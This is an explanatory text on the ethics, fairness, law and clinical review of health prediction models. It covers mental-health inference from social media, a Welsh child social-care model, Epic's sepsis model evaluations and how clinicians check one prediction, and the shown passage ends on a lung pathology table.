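### Harms of wrong predictions

A wrong prediction can cause every harm in the previous section, because an employer who sees "likely bipolar disorder" cannot tell that it is false. It also causes harms that a correct prediction does not.

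A false label tends to spread because staff copy it into referral letters and a later model may take it as an input. Clinicians who see a psychiatric label sometimes attribute physical symptoms to it, so a wrong prediction of anxiety could delay the diagnosis of a heart condition. False labels can also lead to needless interventions, from an unwanted telephone call to medication or detention. When a model misses a patient's condition, the low score may falsely reassure staff or the patient.

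A clinical reviewer can prevent some of these harms and has almost no influence over others.

| Harm | Could a clinician who sees the prediction first prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The patient learns something she did not want to know | Usually, if the service has recorded her wishes and no app or patient portal shows her the result first |
| A leak or theft exposes the prediction | No |
| An insurer, employer, school or police force obtains the clinic's prediction | Sometimes, by leaving it out of letters and reports, although a court may still order disclosure |
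| An outside organisation makes its own prediction | No, because the clinician never sees it |
| A false label enters the record | Often for a diagnosis, by examining the patient first; less often for a forecast |
| The patient receives a needless intervention | Often, by choosing a response that does little harm if the prediction is wrong |
| A low score reassures people falsely | Rarely, because reviewers of flagged cases do not see the patients the model missed |

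Human review alone cannot resolve the privacy concerns raised by inferring health conditions. Services also need access controls, limits on how long they keep scores, and rules about who may receive them.

### How researchers have handled the ethics

Researchers who predict mental health from social media have faced these problems for over a decade, usually without a clinician between the prediction and the person. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum et al., 2019) sorts the problems into three areas.

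- **Ethics committees and the gap around social media research.** Committees exist to protect people who take part in studies. People whose posts end up in a dataset often get no such protection, because the researchers never deal with them directly.
- **Validity, data and machine learning.** This area covers whether a model measures the condition at all, whether it is biased, whether anyone can interpret its output, and whether the methods protect privacy.
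- **Implications for the people affected.** Predictions may help research and treatment, but they also create difficulties for patients, clinicians and platforms, and an intervention built on them can go wrong.

The areas overlap, since a model that has learned to recognise people who talk about a diagnosis, as the previous section described, has a validity problem that becomes an ethical one once somebody acts on its output. De Choudhury, who worked on the taxonomy, summarises its three recommendations in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025). Researchers should involve both clinicians and the subjects of the predictions in the design, disclose their methods and agree on good practice, and consider consequences that ethics committees do not normally examine.

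In *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023) read 129 papers from 2013 to 2022 that predicted mental illness from social media, and recorded whether each mentioned any of 13 ethical practices.

| Practice | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including people in the data | 96% |
| Changing or hiding personal details in published examples | 81% |
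| Possible harms | 50% |
| Review by an ethics board | 39% |
| Removing identifying details from the data | 33% |
| Consent | 24% |
| How the data are stored | 9% |
| Any plan to tell the people or communities studied | 8% |

The practices that papers mention most often mostly help other researchers repeat an experiment, and those that concern the people in the data are generally less common. The average paper mentioned 5.3 of the 13 practices in 2013 and 6.8 in 2021 and 2022. By extending that trend, Ajmani and colleagues estimate that the average will not reach three quarters of the list until 2031.

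These figures measure only what researchers reported, and a team may have stored its data securely without mentioning it. The consent figure, however, also counts papers that only explained why the researchers had not asked for consent, so the share that obtained it may be well below 24%.

Some of those explanations are weak. Several papers from 2015 to 2022 argue that asking social media users for permission could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for this claim and point out that consent normally protects people from coercion. A better version of the argument is that a stranger's request to study someone's posts about suicide could distress them. That is a reason to contact people carefully, perhaps through a forum's moderators, but it does not show that they would rather not be asked.

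### Are public posts free to use?

Researchers usually justify not asking for consent on the grounds that the posts are public. They add that they do not interact with the writers, and that a study limited to volunteers would be smaller and less representative. American ethics boards generally accept this, because the federal definition of research on human subjects does not normally cover the analysis of existing public posts. British committee members are more divided. In one interview study, *From “a fair game” to “a form of covert research”*, members with little experience of such projects tended to hold fixed views, some always requiring direct consent and others treating public posts as open to all.

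For a study of narcissistic traits, Aladağ and colleagues collected 75,985 Reddit posts written between 2008 and 2019, and two psychiatrists labelled 966 of them. A university board exempted the work from full review and waived consent. The researchers kept no usernames and paraphrased the examples they published so that nobody could find the originals with a search engine. They acknowledge that the people who wrote the posts did not agree to this use and may not have expected it.

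The argument works reasonably well for reading the posts and describing their language in aggregate, but it is much weaker for three other things the study did or made possible.

First, the posts were public but the psychiatric labels were not. Someone who posts publicly about arguments at work, for example, has not disclosed a personality disorder. One of the labels applied when a writer might have underlying signs of grandiosity even though the post showed none. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* calls the assessment of mental states from public posts "second-order processing" and treats it as a separate legal and ethical question from access to the posts.

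Second, another label marked posts about someone else who showed the traits. A former partner whom a writer describes as a narcissist may never have used Reddit, and so may not have chosen to make anything public.

Third, the finished model can be applied to people outside the study. The researchers suggest clinical screening and content moderation as possible later uses, and warn about workplace surveillance and malicious profiling. They say the model should remain a research tool under strict ethical oversight. Removing usernames from the training data protects only the people in that dataset, not someone whose employer later runs a similar model on her posts.

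The fact that data are public is a fair argument for using them to study groups, but a poor argument for labelling individuals. De Choudhury likewise writes that public availability does not by itself make it ethical to build prediction models from data.

Researchers can ask people to donate their data instead, as the Instagram study in the previous section did. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of post-traumatic stress in which 238 participants gave informed consent and received $5 a day to record daily video diaries. Donated datasets are small, which can make predictions less accurate. When the researchers trained a typical model on a sample of 20 participants, it predicted new people's symptoms less accurately than guessing the average. Volunteers may also differ from people who would refuse.

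### Predicting mental health problems among children in care

Consent matters most where the person has little power to refuse. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) describes models built from the records of 26,820 children aged 10 to 17 in Wales who had contact with social services. The records came from 18 linked datasets covering health, education and social care. The models are intended for social workers to use when deciding which children might need referral to specialist mental health services.

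The best model had an AUROC of 0.75. Its most influential inputs were the child's age, being in local authority care, substance misuse, temporary exclusion from school, and mental health problems in a parent.

#### Fairness between groups

At the threshold the researchers used, this model identified none of the Black children who had a recorded mental health problem. It was also less likely to identify problems in girls than in boys. Almost 90% of the children were White, so an AUROC for the whole group mostly reflects their results and can hide such failures.

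The result for Black children is a warning, but it is imprecise because the test set contained few of them. Suppose a model finds a quarter of cases in every ethnic group, and the test set includes five Black children with a recorded problem. The model will miss all five about 24% of the time by chance (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Crowley and colleagues therefore consider the ethnic differences hard to interpret. A service still could not use the model on this evidence, because there is no sign that the model works for Black children.

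Lowering the threshold would find more cases in every group but also produce more false flags, and it would not settle what counts as fair. The researchers tested two common definitions of fairness. Equalised odds requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same across groups. Predictive parity requires a flag to be as likely to be right in one group as in another, and likewise for the absence of a flag. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both definitions. In Wales, 21.3% of the boys and 18.4% of the girls had a recorded problem. The table shows a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% for both sexes.

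| | 1,000 boys | 1,000 girls |
|---|---|---|
| Have a recorded problem | 213 | 184 |
| Correctly flagged | 128 | 110 |
| Falsely flagged | 157 | 163 |
| Share of flags that are right | 45% | 40% |

The model treats boys and girls identically by the first definition, yet a flagged girl is more likely than a flagged boy to face a needless assessment. Which definition matters more depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag brings help that children otherwise struggle to get, missed cases are the greater injustice, and the service should compare sensitivity between boys and girls. False flags matter more when the result is an unwelcome investigation.

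Neither definition can correct an unfair label. A child counted as having a problem only if a doctor had diagnosed one or the child was receiving or waiting for specialist services. Crowley and colleagues note that girls and children from ethnic minorities already face disadvantages in getting mental health care. The data would therefore show a Black child with depression who never reached a clinic as having no problem, just as GGzE's records left out unreported incidents.

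A social worker reviewing one child's score cannot see any of this. Someone has to compare results across groups with enough children in each, and that person needs the authority to stop the model's use.

#### Who sees the score, and who holds it

A parent may want to see a child's score, and normally exercises a young child's right to see personal records. But a 16-year-old may have good reason to keep a predicted mental health problem private, especially in a family where social workers suspect abuse. An explanation of the score could also reveal a mother's depression to her child or to a former partner, because a parent's mental health is one of the model's main inputs. A service needs to decide in advance which parts of an explanation each person may see.

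The organisation that holds the score matters even more. A clinic that predicts a mental health problem can offer an appointment, which the family may decline. A local authority can also investigate the family and ask a court to remove the child. If a parent's treatment for depression raises a child's score, and the local authority holds that score, some parents will avoid treatment. A family might accept the same prediction from a school nurse or family doctor who could not use it in care proceedings. The authority could reduce the fear by using scores only to decide whether to offer help and barring them as evidence against parents, but families would have to trust it to keep to that rule.

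The families had no say in this research. The law did not require individual consent because the researchers used anonymised data under the supervision of an information governance panel, and they report that no patients or members of the public helped design the study. This is defensible for research that cannot identify a child, but the same justification does not apply to a working tool, which must attach a score to a name. The team plans to develop its models further in a database meant to support real-time decisions about individual children, which will raise a new question of consent.

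### What patients and clinicians said about sensing behaviour

Some newer systems infer mental states from phones, watches, cameras and microphones. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 102 people about such systems in 2023: 20 adolescent patients, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers, and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. The patients had conditions such as autism, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers recruited through a project that was testing these tools, so the patients may have been more open to them than most. Interviews like these can show what people worry about but not how common each worry is.

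The adolescents worried about unwanted disclosure and about software drawing wrong conclusions about them. One girl feared that a brief sadness would "become a 'thing'" if a system recorded it. Another said that she kept working through her to-do list however stressed she was, so a system that tracked her activity might not detect her stress.

Clinicians worried about missing a patient's deterioration, receiving too many alerts, and being held liable in court for either. One explained that automated depression questionnaires leave out the question about suicidal thoughts because a clinic that asks it takes on an obligation to respond. Inferring suicide risk creates the same obligation, but a hospital that estimates risk continuously and reads the results only on weekdays cannot act on a weekend result until the next weekday. One scholar warned that patients may believe a doctor is watching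 the data when nobody is.

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues recommend a "personalized roadmap", a plan that patient and clinician write together before monitoring begins. It sets out what the system will measure, when and how the patient will see results, what score will lead to action, and what happens if the patient disagrees with an inference. The plan would give patients a practical way to decline information they don't want and to contest a result. Nobody has shown that it works, and it would take time that clinics may not have. Patients also can't help write a plan for a system they don't know about.

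### The law on inferred health data

#### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, which it defines as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, treatment by a professional bound by secrecy, or research with safeguards.

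The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly enough to cover most inferences. In 2022 it held that data are sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from them. That case concerned the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a false prediction of depression is protected as much as a true one. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

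The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This exception would be hard to extend to a diagnosis that the person never stated, so it gives little support to the argument that public posts are free to use.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems in workplaces and schools that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Health Data Space regulation will prohibit organisations that obtain health records for secondary purposes from using them to set insurance terms or decide on job offers. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from 2029.

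In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to remove them. A service that trains its own model should check whether the exception has become law and in what form.

#### United States

The United States has no general equivalent. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that process data for them. It covers a hospital's prediction about a patient, and the hospital may use that prediction in treatment without separate consent. If a social media company makes the same prediction from the person's posts, HIPAA does not normally apply.

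Some states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for a service the consumer requested, and needs a separate signed authorisation to sell it. But the Act exempts publicly available information, so it is unclear whether it covers inferences from public posts.

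Other federal laws restrict what organisations may do with a prediction. The Affordable Care Act bars health insurers from refusing applicants or charging them more because of their health, but the ban does not extend to life or disability insurance. The Americans with Disabilities Act can protect a worker whose employer wrongly regards her as having a disability, so a false prediction may give her a claim, though she would have to find out about the prediction before she could bring one.

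### The case for prediction

Doing without predictions also harms people, although the harm is less visible because there is no decision to criticise. Most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness receive too little treatment or none, according to De Choudhury, and Black and Hispanic people are less likely than others to receive therapy. Children in social care often move between homes, schools and doctors, so there may be no adult who knows them well enough to notice a change. Estimates of the share of these children with mental health problems range from 19% to 38%. Crowley and colleagues argue that linked records could help find these children earlier, before their difficulties continue into adulthood.

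People still make inferences without a model. A teacher decides that a quiet child is fine and a disruptive one is troubled, and no one calculates the teacher's sensitivity for Black children. Researchers found the failure in the Welsh model because they could test it. A service that rejects a model for unfairness should be willing to examine its existing referrals in the same way.

The argument depends on help being available. A child whose problem is detected but who then spends two years on a waiting list has gained little and now has a label. Before using a model, a service should find out whether flagged children would be seen sooner, and whether others would wait longer as a result.

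Prediction can also be done with patients' consent. Since 2018, De Choudhury and clinicians at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, have recruited more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. One model compared each patient's activity with that patient's own healthy periods. It detected 79% of relapses a month ahead, with a specificity of 71% and a positive predictive value of 66%. Those figures imply that about two in five of the periods tested were relapses. If only 5% were, about one in eight of the model's flags would be correct. A patient who has had several relapses and asked for the monitoring might well accept seven unnecessary calls from a nurse she knows to get one that comes before a relapse.

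## What a reviewer can check in one patient's prediction

Once a service adopts a model, a clinician has to judge its output one patient at a time, usually within a few minutes. A careful reviewer can catch some errors this way, such as a prediction based on an out-of-date blood test, but others only become visible across hundreds of patients. The Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use, has had both kinds of problem.

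### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software used by more than half of US hospitals. Its sepsis model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts clinicians when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built the original version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

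In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 stays at their hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert developed sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. In the university's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the lower accuracy to the training label. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that label predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which is little help to patients whose sepsis they overlook.

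In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how well the original model predicts sepsis before clinicians suspect it. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggested that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers discarded later scores.

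| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first suspicious order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than guessing. It missed 80% of sepsis cases, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Clinicians placed at least one of these orders in 94% of all sepsis cases, so most of the patients the model missed still got attention, but without an earlier warning from the model.

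This evaluation is strict because a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis, and early in a stay the record holds little data for any model to use. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its accuracy had partly depended on clinicians' suspicions.

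#### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the 2021 findings and called the researchers' configuration hypothetical, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers' threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but was too low for ward doctors and nurses. However, Michigan's hospital uses 6 for its alerts, and Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and it could not improve the AUROC.

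Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed. That matters if staff respond to the alerts, but those 183 were only about one in 38 of the patients with an alert.

Epic's other complaints are stronger. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports the company's claims that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two earlier studies. Singh agrees that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but argues that a definition based on billing codes is not the one that matters to patients.

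In 2024, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because those organisations measured the effect of the alert together with the staff and procedures around it, and an alert may still speed up treatment when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the benefit is not consistent.

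#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. When the new version flagged a true case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. The study did not measure whether the warnings saved lives.

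False alarms are still common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, the positive predictive value was 14.5% and the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, the positive predictive value was 4% (24 false alerts for each true one) and the AUROC was 0.62. The hourly figures are closer to a reviewer's experience, because a reviewer has to decide what to do when each alert arrives.

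As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### Five checks on one prediction

A clinician can make five checks on a single prediction. The times below are rough estimates for a clinician on the ward with the record open.

| Check | What the reviewer needs to see | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs right and current? | The main values behind the score, when staff measured them, and which are missing | 1 minute if the alert lists them; 5 or more if not |
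| Does the model suit this kind of patient? | A one-page summary of the patients used to build and test it | Under 1 minute for someone who already knows the summary |
| Does the score fit the clinical picture? | The patient | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Does the clinician know something the record lacks? | The patient, a relative or a colleague who knows the patient | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Is the proposed action safe if the score is wrong? | What the alert will set off, and the harms of acting and of waiting | 1 to 2 minutes |

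The reviewer does the quick checks first because finding a wrong input may be enough to reject the prediction before anyone examines the patient. If the patient could be in immediate danger, the clinician should see them first.

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61 and has taken the antipsychotic clozapine for schizophrenia for many years. She is on a medical ward after a fall. At 2 p.m. the new version of the Epic model gives her a score of 31, just above her hospital's threshold of 29. The hospital's analysts have used the outcomes of past patients to convert this score into a probability. The alert reads "12% risk of sepsis" and suggests blood tests, fluids and antibiotics.

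#### Are the inputs right and current?

A score can be wrong because someone mistyped a value, took a reading at an unusual moment or has not repeated a test. Missing values are harder to notice, because software often fills them in. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that reuses a patient's last measurement or, if there is none, substitutes the average for all patients. The model would therefore use average blood results for a very ill patient whose blood nobody has tested.

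The new Epic model has a similar weakness. Its developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so a low score at that stage is not good evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

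The new model has 66 inputs, too many to check one by one, so the reviewer needs to know which ones affected the score most. Ruth's alert lists a heart rate of 118, a temperature of 37.9°C and a raised white cell count. Her nurse sees that a colleague recorded the heart rate just after physiotherapy and that the white cell count is from the previous morning. He measures her heart rate again and gets 104, which is still fast, so he requests a new blood count and continues his review.

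#### Does the model suit this kind of patient?

A model may be unreliable for patients who differ from those its developers studied. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Tuttle and colleagues found that the new version ranked patients over 69 less accurately than younger ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the older group. At a threshold of 25, it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34.

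Psychiatric patients can easily fall outside the group a model was tested on. Kamran and colleagues left psychiatric units out of their study, so its results may not apply there. The Birmingham crisis model study included only patients with at least two earlier crises, so the model is untested for someone in a first episode of illness.

Nobody can look all this up during a shift, so the hospital should put the main exclusions on the alert. Ruth's hospital tested the model on adults on its general wards, a group that includes her, but it has never checked the results for people on clozapine. Her nurse can therefore treat the 12% with more caution, but he can't know whether it is too high or too low.

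#### Does the score fit the clinical picture?

The reviewer compares the score with the patient's appearance, examination and recent course. This matters as much for low scores as for high ones. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) describes a study where models for predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of injuries. A clinician should ignore a low score if the patient is obviously deteriorating.

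A low score may also reflect how the developers defined the start of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many developers use as the training label. A model that is accurate by that definition may therefore warn only after a clinician would want to start antibiotics.

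When the score and the clinical picture agree, the reviewer should check whether they are independent. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a colleague's decision to start treatment.

Nobody has yet treated Ruth for infection. The ward doctor finds her drowsier than she was that morning, with a new cough, crackles at the base of one lung and slightly low oxygen. These findings suggest pneumonia, which can lead to sepsis.

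#### Does the clinician know something the record lacks?

Clinicians often have information that the model does not. In the hospital that Verma and colleagues studied, staff entered diagnoses in a usable form only after discharge, so the model made its predictions without them, even though the doctors on the ward knew them. In mental health care, a clinician may know that a patient's sister has moved in or that his partner has just left.

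A reviewer's knowledge of the patient is most useful when it is specific and bears on the predicted outcome. For example, "her resting heart rate is always about 100" helps explain one of the model's inputs, whereas "she doesn't look septic to me" is only a second forecast. The reviewer should also check that the fact is missing from the record, because the prediction may already reflect it.

The doctor calls Ruth's community psychiatric nurse, who says that Ruth's heart rate has been around 100 for years, a common effect of clozapine. That makes the reading of 104 less worrying. But the nurse has never known Ruth to be this drowsy. She says Ruth smokes heavily and will have had to stop in hospital, which can raise the level of clozapine in the blood and cause drowsiness. The doctor also remembers that clozapine can, in rare cases, cause a dangerous fall in the white cells that fight infection.

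#### Is the proposed action safe if the score is wrong?

A reviewer who is still unsure whether the prediction is right needs to consider the consequences of wrongly acting on it or dismissing it. Dismissing a correct alert delays treatment, while examining the patient again or taking blood does little harm. But Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms may lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from patients who do have sepsis.

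A service can accept more false alarms if the first response is an assessment. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, in which a high score automatically triggered a call to the rapid response team. After the hospital introduced the system, fewer inpatients died and the team received more calls. This association does not prove that the alerts prevented deaths. But calling the team is fairly safe when the score is wrong, since the team can examine the patient and leave.

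Ruth's doctor orders a chest X-ray, blood cultures, a lactate test and a clozapine level, and follows up on the new blood count. She starts antibiotics because of what she heard in Ruth's lungs, and would have done so without the alert. She leaves out the fluids, which Ruth does not seem to need. She waits for the results before deciding whether to stop the clozapine, because stopping it suddenly can bring back psychosis.

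The five checks have taken the staff nearly 20 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. At 20 minutes per alert, that would take 7 to 12 hours per case. Many of these alerts are repeats for the same patient, and reviewers can often stop early, but staff still cannot do all five checks for every alert.

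### When the clinician and the model disagree

A reviewer may complete the checks and still disagree with the model. Verma and colleagues provide evidence of how often each is right. They developed a model to predict death or transfer to intensive care among general medical patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. On weekdays between April and August 2019, a research assistant asked nurses, resident physicians and attending physicians which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The clinicians made 3,374 predictions for 960 hospital stays, without seeing the model's output.

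The researchers picked one clinician's prediction at random for each stay and compared it with the model's highest score from the previous 48 hours. They repeated this 500 times. The table gives the median results.

| Who considered the patient high risk? | Stays | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinician and model | 11 | 60% |
| Only the model | 23 | 35% |
| Only the clinician | 54 | 27% |
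| Neither | 872 | 3.7% |

When only the model gave a warning, it was right about a third of the time. If reviewers had dismissed all 23 of those alerts because they disagreed, they would have missed about eight patients who went on to die or need intensive care. Reviewers should therefore have a specific reason for an override, such as a wrong input or a known explanation for an abnormal sign. The clinicians' own warnings were almost as accurate. Of the 54 patients whom only a clinician considered high risk, about 14 died or went to intensive care.

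Clinicians alone identified about 33% of the patients who died or needed intensive care, and the model alone identified about 25%. Counting a patient as high risk if either the clinicians or the model gave a warning raised the share identified to 49%, with two false alarms for each true one. The hospital's physicians and nurses had said they would accept no more false alarms than that.

Neither the model nor the clinicians were clearly better overall. The model's AUROC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, but this measure favours the model because the clinicians gave yes-or-no answers, which cannot rank patients finely. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the model scored 0.32 and the clinicians 0.33. Attending physicians (0.37) and residents (0.38) scored higher than nurses (0.27), although the study was not designed to compare professions. The model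 predicted intensive care admissions better, while the physicians predicted deaths better, perhaps partly because they knew which patients had chosen not to have intensive care.

The study covers one hospital and includes only 61 patients who died or needed intensive care. Four of the researchers had co-invented a similar system that a start-up acquired. Clinicians never saw the model's warnings, so the study cannot show how they would have responded.

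### What one case cannot show

Suppose Ruth's X-ray confirms pneumonia, the antibiotics work and she never develops sepsis. A single outcome like this is very weak evidence that 12% was too high, and the antibiotics may have prevented sepsis.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains that calibration is a property of a group of predictions. To test the 12% estimate, the hospital has to follow many patients with the same estimate, and even 100 is too few for a precise answer. If the true risk is 12%, the number of cases among 100 patients will vary by chance, usually between 6 and 19. Among 1,000 patients it will usually be between 100 and 140, which is enough to rule out a true risk of 8% or 16%.

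A reviewer also cannot tell from one case whether the model performs worse for some groups, as the Welsh social care model did for girls. Ruth's doctor might treat only two people on clozapine in a year, too few to reveal such differences, so the hospital has to find them by auditing predictions for whole groups of patients.

Reviewers who check alerts one at a time also can't measure a decline in accuracy over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an algorithm whose predictive value fell significantly when the covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. If the share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 12%, a nurse who reviews 25 alerts can expect three correct ones instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that the original Epic model didn't need US Food and Drug Administration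 review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals. Each hospital therefore had to do its own monitoring. Reviewers can help by recording why they rejected an alert, as long as someone counts the reasons.

### The patients who never trigger an alert

A person who reviews only alerts never sees the patients the model missed. In the Toronto study, the model would have produced alerts for 34 of the 960 stays. About 15 of those patients died or went to intensive care, and so did about 46 patients without an alert. Even careful review of the alerts would not have helped those 46 patients. Clinicians had independently identified about 14 of them, so staff have good reason to keep making their own assessments of patients without alerts.

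Reviewers who see only a model's alerts can also think the model is better than it is. They can count the false alerts, but not the patients who needed an alert and didn't get one. If a hospital raises the alert threshold, reviewers will get fewer alerts, and a larger share of them will usually be correct. The model will seem to have improved, even though it now misses more patients.

Reviewers can also add to the missed cases by dismissing an alert. To spare staff repeated alerts, many hospitals silence them for some hours after a patient's first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which then blocks a later, necessary one. If Ruth's nurse had dismissed her alert at 2 p.m. because of the misleading heart rate,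 a system with that rule would have given no further warning until 10 p.m., even if her score had doubled.

If a mental health team works from a list of the 25 highest scores, the patient ranked 26th is not flagged. Staff therefore need a way to get help for a patient who worries them without a score to justify it. When they use it for someone the model did not flag, the hospital should record the case as a possible miss.

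## Measuring whether review reduces errors

A reviewer who overrides a model corrects some of its errors but also replaces some of its correct outputs with wrong ones. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. The remaining errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through, *e*(1 − *c*), and the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*w*:

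error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without review the error is *e*, so review reduces errors only if

*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as models improve, because a better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change. The table shows the share of right outputs at which the reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct.

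| Model's error rate | Break-even if the reviewer corrects 20% of errors | Break-even if the reviewer corrects 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of how people combine advice with their own information. When a person and an AI have different information, they can make better decisions together than either would alone. But if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the two together.

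### The lung pathology study

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the figures needed to apply this condition. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, diagnosed 658 cases from digital slides. Their tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and identifying where a tumour had started. Each pathologist read every case twice, once with the model's predicted diagnosis and once without it, with a four-week break between rounds. They made 5,264 readings with the model.

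| | Model's prediction was right | Model's prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's final diagnosis was right | 4,800 | 26 |
| Pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong | 344 | 94 |
| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

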